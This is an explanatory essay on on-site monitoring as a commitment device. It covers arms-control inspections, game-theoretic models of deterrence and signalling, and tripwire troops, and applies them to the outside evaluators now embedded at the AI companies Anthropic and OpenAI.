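# Third-party on-site monitoring as a commitment device in arms control and AI governance

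## What on-site monitoring is and how it could make a promise believable

On-site monitoring means sending people to check compliance at the place where a violation would occur, either on visits or permanently. States have used it for decades to check missile bases, weapons factories and nuclear reactors. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models), pledged to let outside assessors work inside their companies for a similar purpose. The state or company that admits the monitors is called the host.

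Hosts accept on-site monitoring because promises of restraint are hard to believe. Suppose two rival states agree to stop building a certain missile. Both are safer if both stop, but each would gain most by building the missile in secret while the other kept its word, and both know this. Even a sincere state's promise therefore does little by itself to reassure its rival, which cannot tell an honest promise from a dishonest one. Economists call this a commitment problem. EconPort's *Commitment Problems and Devices*, a teaching page on game theory, defines it as a situation in which people cannot reach their goals because they cannot make credible threats or promises.

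A commitment device is an arrangement an actor makes so that breaking its own promise is harder or leaves it worse off. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. He noted that ancient enemies exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass, and exchanged spies so that authentic information could pass between them. On-site inspectors serve a purpose similar to that of the exchanged spies.

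Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* gives two conditions for a commitment to work: others must be able to observe it, and the actor must be unable to reverse it. On-site monitoring makes a commitment easier to observe but does little to make it irreversible, because the host can nearly always send the inspectors home. The host can't easily do this unnoticed, though. Whether expelling inspectors openly would harm the host enough to deter it depends on how other governments, customers or regulators react, which the inspectors can't control.

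### Verification, at a distance and on the spot

Monitoring is part of verification. SIPRI's *Verification*, a mid-1980s book by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines verification as demonstrating compliance with treaty obligations with evidence. Monitors gather data, analysts process and interpret them, and someone decides whether an odd event is a violation or a false alarm. Political leaders then judge how much it matters and choose a response, which may be to do nothing. Inspectors can improve the early stages but have much less influence on the later ones, where people who agree on what the evidence is may still disagree about what it means.

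Remote monitoring is checking without people at the site, using satellites, seismometers, cameras, other sensors or transmitted data. Diplomats call a state's own satellites and other sensors "national technical means" when it uses them to check another state from outside that other state's territory.

Diplomats have also tended to call inspections intrusive and satellites non-intrusive, a distinction SIPRI finds strange. The book imagines strangers who photograph a householder's property from the air, monitor the telephone and post, and question visitors as they leave. By customary usage the strangers have not intruded, because they have not set foot on the property. SIPRI adds that a state unwilling to accept a monitoring method, however remote, can interfere with it or spoof it if the state will bear the costs and risks. Remote monitoring therefore also needs some tolerance from the host,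 but an inspection, unlike a satellite pass, cannot start without the host's consent.

Monitoring by people and monitoring by sensors also overlap more than the terms suggest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international body that inspects civil nuclear plants, leaves tamper-proof cameras in many of them. That is remote monitoring, but someone had to go inside to install the cameras. Inspectors also carry equipment. Under START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allots each American team five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones. A companion annex, the department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, provides for television cameras at a monitored factory gate. In practice, the choice is usually between using instruments alone and using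 them with people present.

### Forms of presence

A baseline inspection records what is at a site at the start, so that later inspectors can compare. Routine inspections follow a schedule. A challenge inspection is one that another party demands at short notice because it suspects a violation. *Verification and implementation*, from nonproliferation-elearning.eu, distinguishes these three types. A useful hybrid is the short-notice visit that a party may make without accusing anyone. The 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate- and shorter-range ground-launched missiles, at first allowed each side up to 20 such visits a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Treaty Mission*. Because the treaty set a quota, neither side needed evidence of cheating to justify a visit.

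A resident inspector is one posted permanently at the site. The INF Treaty let the United States keep up to 30 resident inspectors at the gate of a missile plant in Votkinsk, in the Urals, day and night, and gave the Soviet Union the same right at a plant in Utah. The United States monitored Votkinsk because the plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and now assembled the permitted SS-25, which looked much like it from outside. *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that Washington wanted to be sure that only SS-25s left the plant.

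The American monitors at Votkinsk could watch the gate and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. Monitors who are always at a site but cannot enter its buildings can know less about what is inside than visiting inspectors who are allowed in.

### What people at the site might add

Arguments for on-site monitoring often conflate four possible effects. Monitors may observe what sensors miss. The host may show good faith by admitting them. Their presence may give the host more to lose from a violation, and they may serve as witnesses whom others believe. Each effect can occur without the other three, so it helps to consider them separately.

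The most straightforward task of on-site monitors is observation. A satellite photograph can show a missile silo, but not how many warheads sit on the missile inside. *Verification Compliance and Enforcement* (2015) records that *New START*, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, let inspectors confirm the number of warheads on Russian missiles picked at random. Two former directors of the American inspection agency, writing in Defense One (2020), credited inspections with establishing what was inside buildings, silos and production plants. They had run the programme and had every reason to think well of it, but the limits of satellite photographs don't depend on their testimony.

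A host can show good faith by admitting inspectors, whatever they later find. Admission can work as a costly signal, an act that reveals an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by it. Drinking from a shared glass is one such signal, since someone who had poisoned the wine wouldn't drink it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting evaluators before any law required it and whether or not competitors followed. How much that reveals depends on how much a company with something to hide would risk by doing the same. If the host chooses the rooms, the interviewees and the published text, a dishonest host can also admit evaluators with little risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) distinguished showing good faith from checking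 compliance, saying that Washington and Moscow would both want monitoring to foster cooperation and transparency as well as to confirm compliance.

One argument for on-site monitoring is that it makes violations harder to hide. A violator may be able to evade a satellite simply by working under a roof. To deceive an inspector with a right to enter, the host must falsify records, coach staff and keep certain doors shut, and each step involves more people who might talk. The host could instead refuse entry or expel the inspector, but that would itself raise the alarm. Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Secretary in the New START negotiations, made this case to the Senate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reports his testimony that up to 18 short-notice inspections a year would deter cheating because each side would know that the other had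 a good chance of uncovering discrepancies. Warner was asking senators to approve a treaty he had helped to negotiate. His testimony states the theory clearly, but he gave it before any inspections under the treaty had taken place.

An on-site monitor is useful as a witness when the host already knows the facts but nobody will take its word for them. Anthropic publishes reports on its models that run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An outsider who chooses what to report could fix that, if she is free to speak. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions,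 and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. An inspector who isn't allowed to report what she sees can still improve the host's conduct, but she can't confirm the host's claims to outsiders.

The companies said they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. States have the same worry about weapons designs. This problem is called the transparency-security trade-off, because access good enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets and so weaken the host. The trade-off is awkward in AI because, according to one of Reuters' sources, the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

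### Who sends the inspector

The inspectors at Votkinsk came from the rival, the United States. It set up its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out the INF inspections, and the same agency escorted foreign teams visiting American sites, according to the findings in *section 2595* of the US Code. A rival's inspector has a strong incentive to find violations, so a clean report from her carries weight in her own country. But because she works for a rival, the host also has the most to fear from her spying.

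An international body such as the IAEA answers to many states at once. Agreements among many parties need such institutions, whereas the two sides of a bilateral treaty can check each other's compliance themselves. The states that run the institution may come to value it for its own sake. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that taking part in monitoring gives parties a stake in the treaty's future. The body also depends on its members for money and access to sites, and it inspects some of those members.

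A monitor can also be a firm that the host pays. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They feared capture, in which a monitor comes to serve the interests of those it monitors. This can happen to any inspector who stays long enough, but direct payment makes it happen sooner.

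A third party, strictly, is a monitor that is neither the party under inspection nor its rival. The IAEA qualifies, and so does Accenture on paper, though the open letter disputes how far it does in substance. The Americans at Votkinsk do not qualify, because they were inspecting a rival. Some of the best-documented inspections in history were therefore cases of rivals checking each other, and we have to be careful about applying their lessons to an independent evaluator.

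### Soldiers and inspectors

Governments also station troops with an ally to make a promise to defend it believable. A tripwire force is too small to stop an attack, but it is placed so that attacking it is expected to draw in its home country. The Western garrisons in Cold War Berlin are the usual example.

Inspectors are only partly like soldiers stationed with an ally, because a different party makes the commitment. A government that sends soldiers shows its ally and the ally's enemy that it will fight, whereas a host that admits inspectors shows that it will hold back. A breach also has different consequences, since governments face heavy pressure to respond when their soldiers are killed but can more easily ignore the expulsion of an inspector. Research on troops can help answer the narrower question of whether people on the ground are more persuasive than words or distant forces.

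### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to internal systems, records or staff. In Amodei's essay, these evaluators verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged employee-level access, meaning access comparable to that of their own staff. By mid-October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company hardware and internal tools at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) judged the terms well short of the pledge. Amodei likened the arrangement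 to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic itself admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

"The site" is harder to identify at an AI company than it was at Votkinsk. A training run takes place on computers that may be far from the office, and an evaluator with the right credentials could read its logs from home. A desk at the office probably helps the evaluator talk to employees more than it helps them get data. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

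### Selection, and what each kind of evidence can contribute

States that admit inspectors may be the ones that meant to comply anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 states intend to keep a treaty and 40 intend to cheat. All 60 honest states admit inspectors, and so do 10 of the cheats, who expect to fool them. If the inspectors change nobody's behaviour, 10 of the 70 hosts (about 14%) will violate the treaty, compared with all 30 states that refused. A researcher comparing the two groups could mistake this difference for deterrence.

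Yet the same sorting is useful to a government that only wants to know whom to trust. Before any state admitted inspectors, each had a 60% chance of being honest; among those that admitted them, about 86% are honest. Admitting inspectors can therefore signal honesty even if their presence deters no violations, and researchers who don't separate the two effects can mistake one for the other. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If inspectors go mostly where suspicion is greatest, their presence will coincide with violations they didn't cause.

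Formal models avoid this problem by assuming what each party intends. They can show when admitting monitors would be a credible signal, but not whether real hosts meet those conditions. Statistical studies of troops and peacekeepers cover many cases, but governments chose where to send them for reasons connected with the outcome. The histories of arms control come closest to the stakes of an AI agreement, but they are few, and states signed the treaties they found acceptable. States also seem to have allowed the most access where they had the least to hide. SIPRI observes that the treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the sea bed allow unlimited inspection by any party, and that the inspections carried out in Antarctica have had very little military or political significance.

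In regulated industries, researchers can sometimes assign inspectors at random, which removes selection bias. But a factory that gets an inspector this way has shown nothing about its intentions, so these field trials can measure deterrence and detection but not good faith. Design studies for AI agreements can examine whether a scheme is technically feasible, and proposed rules for evaluators show where informed people expect problems, but neither observes a host under inspection. The closest evidence comes from the evaluators now working inside two AI companies. Both companies volunteered and helped set the terms, and METR's team at Anthropic only began working on site in October 2026.

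## What formal models predict about inspectors and credible promises

A formal model of a promise sets out who acts when, what each side knows and what each would gain, so that a theorist can work out which promises a self-interested actor would keep. Much of this work starts from Schelling's point that binding oneself can be a source of power. *Introduction* (Reiter, 2025), the opening chapter of a book on the subject, describes the problem Schelling was addressing in the 1950s, when the United States had taken on security commitments around the world and needed others to believe it would go to war over them.

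Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their commitments credible. A leader sinks costs by spending money now, for instance on mobilising troops, that she can't recover whatever she does next. A leader ties her hands by ensuring that she will suffer later if she backs down, for instance by making a public pledge that voters would punish her for abandoning. She suffers no penalty if she keeps the pledge or if nobody ever tests it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also raises the risk of war.

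Fearon's distinction was about threats to fight, but it also applies to promises of restraint. A host that lets inspectors see its secrets sinks a cost, because it can't take the information back by expelling them. It ties its hands if expelling them later would bring a penalty, such as sanctions or the loss of a large customer. Such a penalty has a drawback similar to the one Fearon found, because a host that catches an inspector spying might have good reason to expel her and would still face the penalty.

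Admitting inspectors can therefore sink costs and tie hands at once, and a signal that does both may work differently from one that does only one. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, made this point about mobilisation, which costs money immediately and also improves a state's chances in a war. Bluffing became possible once he included both effects in one model. Some hosts that pay to admit inspectors may therefore not intend to comply.

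Resident inspectors don't fit neatly into either of Fearon's categories, because the host bears their cost over months or years. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls these instalment costs. In his example, the United States incurs a sunk cost when it builds a nuclear base in an allied country and instalment costs when it maintains the base. Some instalment costs are irrevocable. The signaller could stop incurring others, and Quek argues that these may need a tied-hands penalty to be credible. Access to a factory or an office is usually revocable, so an inspector's presence today is weak evidence that she will still be there next year, unless the host would face a substantial penalty for expelling her.

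Quek also describes reducible costs, which the signaller incurs now but can recover by keeping its word. An example would be a deposit that a host gets back after several years of clean inspections. In his experiments, small sunk, tied-hands or instalment costs made a signal no more credible than one with no cost, and only large ones helped. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were small. If that result holds for inspections, a host that makes a few minor concessions on access may gain no trust from them.

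Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to costly signals as the theory predicts. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sinking costs and tying hands affected the members' judgments of resolve. But resolve is willingness to fight, and politicians might judge a promise of restraint differently.

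### How much detection a promise needs

The simplest model of deterrence ignores signals. Suppose a host gains g from a violation if monitors miss it and loses L if they catch it, which they do with probability D. The violation is worth (1 − D)g − DL on average, so the host does at least as well by complying when D ≥ g/(g + L).

Remote monitoring detects a violation with probability r. Inspectors are present with probability q, and when present they catch a share d of the violations that remote monitoring misses. The overall probability of detection is therefore D = r + (1 − r)qd.

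This example uses the invented values g = 4, L = 6, r = 0.25 and d = 0.6. The probability of detection must reach 4/10, or 40%. Remote monitoring provides 25%, which leaves 15 percentage points for inspectors. Inspectors who are always there would add 45 points, so they need to be there a third of the time. The table shows how these results change with the loss from getting caught when everything else stays the same.

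| Loss if caught (L) | Detection needed | Inspectors' presence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | none |
| 6 | 40% | 33% of the time |
| 4 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 67% | 93% |
| 1 | 80% | more than 100% |

In the last row, even permanent inspectors fail to secure compliance, because they raise detection only to 70%. Inspectors can still largely make up for weak penalties. The penalty would have to be 12 with remote monitoring alone, but about 1.7 is enough when inspectors are always present. Below 1.7, a government that wants compliance has to raise the penalty or find better inspectors.

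Inspectors are also most useful where remote monitoring is poor. If satellites alone detected 40% of violations, the host in the second row would comply without any visits, and if they detected 90%, permanent inspectors could add only six percentage points. Whether physical presence deters better than distant sensors therefore depends on what the sensors miss.

The formula also assumes that monitors catch the violation early enough to take away the gain. If the host keeps its gain of 4 even when caught, the probability of detection must reach g/L, which is 67% when L is 6, and inspectors must be present 93% of the time instead of 33%. A violation that yields its gain quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring than one that takes years, even if the stakes are the same.

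### Inspection games

So far q and d have been fixed numbers, but a real violator would study the inspectors' habits and time its violation accordingly. Inspection games model this behavior. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes one as a contest between an inspector and an inspectee who may want to break an obligation and plans any violation strategically. The aim is to find the best inspection scheme, ideally one that leads the inspectee to behave legally. According to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field grew out of arms-control studies in the 1960s and spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The survey treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The difference from an ordinary test is that someone may have picked the data to mislead the statistician.

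An early example is *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events. She might check products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or earth tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. Dresher allowed for the possibility that the other side had tampered with the pool she samples from.

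A fixed quota of visits can be a weakness. Suppose a treaty allows one visit in two months, a visit always catches a violation in progress, and g and L are 4 and 6 as before. If the inspector uses her visit in the first month, the host can cheat safely in the second. If she always saves it for the second month, the host cheats in the first. Her best plan is to visit in the first month with probability 2/7 and otherwise in the second, but the host can still expect to gain about 1.1 by cheating.

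Suppose instead that the inspector draws lots each month and visits with probability 0.4. The host gains nothing on average by cheating in either month. The inspector makes 0.8 visits on average, fewer than under the quota, but deters cheating better because the host can never be sure that the visits have run out. Running out matters less with a larger quota, such as the 20 short-notice visits a year under the INF Treaty, until only a few visits remain. Resident inspectors avoid the problem because they have no quota to exhaust.

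Inspectors also have a commitment problem. Visits are expensive and can strain goodwill, so an inspector who is confident that the host is complying would rather not visit. A host that expects this may cheat. The inspector can address this by committing in advance to a rate of inspection and keeping to it even when it seems pointless. This approach is called *inspector leadership*, and *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) applies it to inspections repeated over time. The tests used in such inspections can raise false alarms or miss violations. Over a long enough series of inspections, an inspector can choose between tests using only the average time until an alarm when the host is complying and the average time when it is cheating.

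More recent models are detailed enough to help with budgets. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) models an inspectorate with limited funds choosing among safeguards at a gas centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium. It combines a game between the inspectorate and the state with simulations of how the state might divert material or misuse the plant. Such a model can help an agency decide where to put its inspectors once they have access, but it doesn't address whether a state would grant that access or what others should conclude if the state grants it.

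### What a host reveals by admitting inspectors

In another invented example, suppose a host gains 5 if outsiders believe it is honest, loses 2 from the secrets exposed by admitting inspectors, and loses 8 if it is exposed as a violator. A host that refuses inspectors gets 0. An honest host gains 3 overall by admitting them, so it does.

Whether a violator admits inspectors depends on how likely they are to detect it. If they detect 60% of violators, a violator can expect 0.4 × 5 − 2 − 0.6 × 8, or −4.8, so it refuses. Only honest hosts then admit inspectors, and outsiders can trust any host that does. If the inspectors detect only 20%, a violator can expect 0.8 × 5 − 2 − 0.2 × 8, or 0.4, so it admits them too, and outsiders can't learn from admission whether a host is honest. Violators start refusing inspectors when the detection rate rises above 3/13, about 23%.

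A clean report from the weaker inspectors is still slight evidence that the host is honest. If outsiders think there is a 60% chance that a host is honest, and both kinds of host admit inspectors who catch 20% of violators, a clean report should raise their estimate only to 65%. The calculation for the violator assumed that this is enough to win their trust. If outsiders are harder to persuade, the violator has less to gain by risking inspection.

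Now suppose the honest host's secrets are worth 6. It would lose 1 by admitting inspectors, so it refuses, as a violator would. Refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than it looks, and officials who treat it as proof can make a serious mistake, as American officials did over Iraq before the 2003 war.

The loss from exposed secrets does less here to separate honest hosts from violators than the term "costly signal" might suggest. Both lose 2 by admitting inspectors, but only the violator risks being caught. A larger loss from admission could make up for weak inspectors. With a 20% chance of detection, any loss between 2.4 and 5 would deter violators from admitting inspectors while honest hosts still did so. But if inspectors could never detect anything, no loss would separate the two, because both value being believed at 5.

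A penalty for cheating can separate honest actors from dishonest ones without any chance of detection, if the honest ones value cooperation more. *International Institutions*, a draft paper (Martin 2010), models states that join an institution, win another state's cooperation and then decide whether to cheat. Reliable states get more from lasting cooperation than unreliable ones do. For example, if cheating is worth 10, and lasting cooperation is worth 7 to a reliable state and 3 to an unreliable one, both cheat without an institution. If the institution can impose a penalty of 5, cheating is worth only 5, so the reliable state cooperates and the unreliable one still cheats.

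Martin then adds an entry cost. If it is between 5 and 7, only reliable states join. If it is lower, unreliable states can join and exploit the others, and if it is higher, nobody joins. She calls the middle range a "sweet spot" and points out that unreliable states can never gain from an entry cost. This suggests being wary of monitoring agreements that demand almost nothing of the host, but also that demanding too much access can drive away reliable hosts.

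Martin discusses a real case in which an agreement seems only to have attracted states that were already likely to comply. Jana von Stein, a political scientist, studied states that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency restrictions. After accounting for the factors that led states to sign, she found that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain them. Looking only at how well signatories complied could easily have made the commitment seem more effective than it was.

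Scott Helfstein modelled nuclear inspections in a 2009 article in the Nonproliferation Review. He questioned the usual argument that innocent states welcome inspectors while states seeking the bomb obstruct them, because actual states have behaved less predictably. In his model, states choose how far to cooperate, and they lose secrets or opportunities when inspections are effective. Proliferators behave differently from other states only when proliferation is likely and the costs of punishment are moderate.

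The example with the secrets suggests why both conditions might matter. Outsiders who already trust a host have little more to offer it for admitting inspectors. Now suppose outsiders impose a penalty of 6 on any host that refuses. A violator would then rather admit the 60% inspectors, for an expected payoff of −4.8, than refuse. The honest host with secrets worth 6 also admits them, losing 1 instead of 6. Because every host admits inspectors, admission no longer helps outsiders tell honest hosts from violators, and the inspectors have to find the violators themselves. A law that required every frontier developer to admit evaluators would have a similar effect. Evaluators could catch more violations than under a voluntary scheme, but a company could no longer show good faith just by admitting them.

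### The transparency-security trade-off

In an arms agreement, the harm from exposed secrets depends on what the other side does with them, whereas the examples so far treat it as fixed. Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a theory around this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to arm than by racing. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state can prove that it isn't cheating by giving its rival enough access. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states seldom do this.

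In their main model one state could arm and the other might respond, by attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. In each period the potential armer decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes obvious at once. If it fails, the rival still notices the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the armer is open to monitoring. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the armer keeps to a deal if

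[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding arms and conflict, which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the armer would be with the new weapons than if the rival caught and punished it, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the chance that cheating is detected multiplied by the reward the armer would lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

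This condition sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If the rival's own satellites and spies meet it, the two sides can make a "closed" deal without inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, in which the armer cooperates with the monitoring. An open deal must also meet a security requirement, which is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the rival would do better by using the information in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the deal.

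Together the requirements set a minimum and a maximum for monitoring, and sometimes the minimum is higher than the maximum. The deterrence example needed 40% detection. If inspections thorough enough to reach 35% would already reveal enough to tempt the rival to strike, no level of access would work, even though both sides would prefer a deal to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman find, surprisingly, that a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing useful except whether the host is arming, so that it creates no security problem. This holds even when the host could build a decisive weapon quickly and the rival would be slow to react. With perfect monitoring, a rival that agreed to the deal would learn of any cheating immediately and would be no worse off than if it had never agreed. Both sides would meanwhile save the cost of arming. The result doesn't depend on monitoring being perfect.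 They conclude that distrust alone can't explain why arms control is scarce. In an online appendix, they show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Making the weapon is quick, small-scale work that could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to search places full of other secrets. The trade-off is also milder for a state with a free press and civilian-owned plants than for one whose army runs the factories.

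The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory well. The great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the yard. They did not agree to limit aircraft or armies, since civilian factories could switch to military planes and trained civilians could quickly become soldiers. Inspectors could have checked those limits, as Allied supervisors had done in Germany after the First World War. Britain objected because it wanted to hide its depleted stocks, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", rather than any forbidden weapon. If inspectors had revealed the shortage, France might have doubted Britain's guarantee to defend it against Germany.

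Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to Iraq after 1990 and to the Cold War, where satellites made some closed deals possible and redesigned inspections allowed the open deal on intermediate-range missiles. The arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't estimate how much spending the trade-off caused. They chose cases that varied in period and type of weapon, but they knew how each had ended. To judge how severe the trade-off was, they relied heavily on what officials said at the time. An official who disliked an agreement for other reasons could easily have cited secrecy, so these statements are better evidence that governments took the problem seriously than of how often it was decisive.

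In theory, a third party could avoid the trade-off by going wherever it needed to and reporting only whether the host was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this would eliminate the problem if both sides trusted the monitor. But one side might doubt that the monitor would report a violation, and the other might fear that its enemy had planted spies among the inspectors. A third party therefore needs independence and good security as much as technical skill.

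### When nobody acts on a violation

All these models assume that a violator suffers a loss after detection. In the deterrence example, that loss, L, follows automatically. If L is 6 but governments act on only one detected violation in three, the expected loss falls to 2, and inspectors must be present 93% of the time instead of 33%. If governments act on only one in six, the expected loss is 1, and even permanent inspectors can't deter the violation, although they are just as able to detect it.

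Cheating may go unpunished because sanctions and arms build-ups hurt the states that undertake them, and because evidence is often open to dispute. In their main analysis, Coe and Vaynman avoid the problem of disputed evidence by assuming that the signal of cheating is public and that there are no false alarms. They say that occasional false alarms wouldn't overturn their results but would make deals harder to sustain, since even a compliant host might be punished. They also cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on why a state might keep evidence of cheating to itself. Publishing it can weaken other states' reasons to comply or make later violations harder to detect.

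Martin models the uncertainty by treating institutions as "weak commitment" devices, whose penalties restrain some members but not others. She cites a finding that allies break their promises in wartime about 25% of the time, even though they lose something by doing so.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a host that blocks monitoring before arming triggers an immediate response, while one that cheats secretly during monitoring may go undetected for a while.

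The inspector's identity matters here too. A rival that catches a violation can carry out the punishment itself, for example by building the missiles it had agreed to give up. An independent evaluator who finds a violation inside an AI company can report it, if her contract allows, or walk out. She depends on regulators, customers or the company's own board for any further action.

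## Troops and peacekeepers on the ground: statistical studies and survey experiments

Governments use tripwire forces to try to guarantee a response to an attack. They have done so often enough since the Second World War for researchers to study the results statistically. Peacekeepers provide further evidence and are closer to independent inspectors than tripwire forces are, because they are third parties and few people expect their home countries to go to war on their behalf.

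### The case for tripwire forces

Schelling's example was West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. Its garrison of about 12,000 Allied soldiers, 7,000 of them American, had no hope of defeating the Soviet army, but Schelling credited it with deterring an attack. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and he thought their deaths would guarantee a wider war because the pride and reputation of the United States would be at stake. West Berlin was also too small for the Allies to overlook the loss of even a piece of it.

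A treaty looked weaker than troops on the ground. The United States wrote loopholes into its post-war alliances, some of which let each member decide how far to intervene. France had found a way out of its promise to Czechoslovakia in 1938, but a U.S. president would find it much harder to explain away the deaths of American soldiers. In Fearon's terms, a tripwire ties a government's hands, and it costs little to set up. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, defends tripwires partly by arguing that scholars underestimate them because they are cheap. It traces their power to nationalism in the country that sends the troops.

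None of this requires the soldiers to detect anything. The strategist Glenn Snyder noted in 1961 that a Soviet attack would be obvious as soon as the attackers crossed the border, and that a tripwire force was meant to draw in the outside nuclear powers. Inspectors, by contrast, are usually there because a violation would otherwise be hard to see.

### What the archives show

Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that soldiers' deaths would force a government to fight. The United States withdrew its peacekeepers from Beirut after the 1983 attack and from Mogadishu after the 1993 attack, and the public didn't object either time. By late October 1941, German submarines had attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%.

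They also argue that an attacker who does expect a response may still gamble on a fait accompli, seizing the territory before reinforcements arrive. The defender then faces a longer and bloodier war to retake it and may decide not to try. On this view, only a force large enough to slow or defeat the attack will deter it.

Reiter and Poast tested the argument on three historical cases, chosen because the number of troops varied and good documents survive. The method yields no statistical estimate, but Korea is a useful case because the American presence there shrank within a year. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim estimated up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400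 American troops remained. Officials in Washington had recognised that the cuts would reduce the force to a tripwire. In April 1950 Stalin approved an invasion that Kim promised would be over in days, and told him that "Southerners and Americans should not have time to come to their senses."

These documents are good evidence that Stalin cared about the number of American troops. They are weaker evidence that the withdrawal caused the war, since the Communists won the Chinese civil war and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb between his refusal and his approval. Reiter and Poast don't claim that the withdrawal was necessary and sufficient, but they reject a popular rival explanation, that Stalin stopped believing the United States would fight after a speech in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson appeared to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. Soviet and Chinese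 officials privately called the speech a smokescreen, and Stalin kept worrying about American intervention.

The United States intervened within days of the invasion. Even a government that will fight can therefore fail to deter an attacker who expects to win before help arrives.

The case of Belgium in 1914 is more speculative. Germany's plan depended on crossing Belgium quickly, and its designer, Schlieffen, wrote in 1912 that this would be very difficult if the English army was there. Reiter and Poast infer that a substantial British force would have deterred Germany and that a token one probably wouldn't have. Britain sent neither, so there is no way to test their inference.

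According to archives that opened after Schelling wrote, neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev later intended to invade West Berlin, so the garrison had no planned attack to deter. In 1961, when refugees were pouring out of East Germany, Communist officials discussed closing the border and how the West would react, but not taking the city. A defender of tripwires could reply that Soviet leaders never considered an invasion because the garrison made it too dangerous. Successful deterrence may leave few documents behind, so the absence of a plan is weaker evidence against Schelling's account of the garrison as a tripwire than it first appears.

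### Would the public demand a response?

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the theory's assumption about public opinion. *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (Good Authority, 2018) describes their experiment on 1,200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. Musgrave and Ward randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios to estimate how much each one changed support for American intervention.

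| Feature of the scenario | Approximate change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country, compared with none | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops, compared with none | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | +5 |
| UN Security Council approval | +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success, compared with near certainty | −6 |
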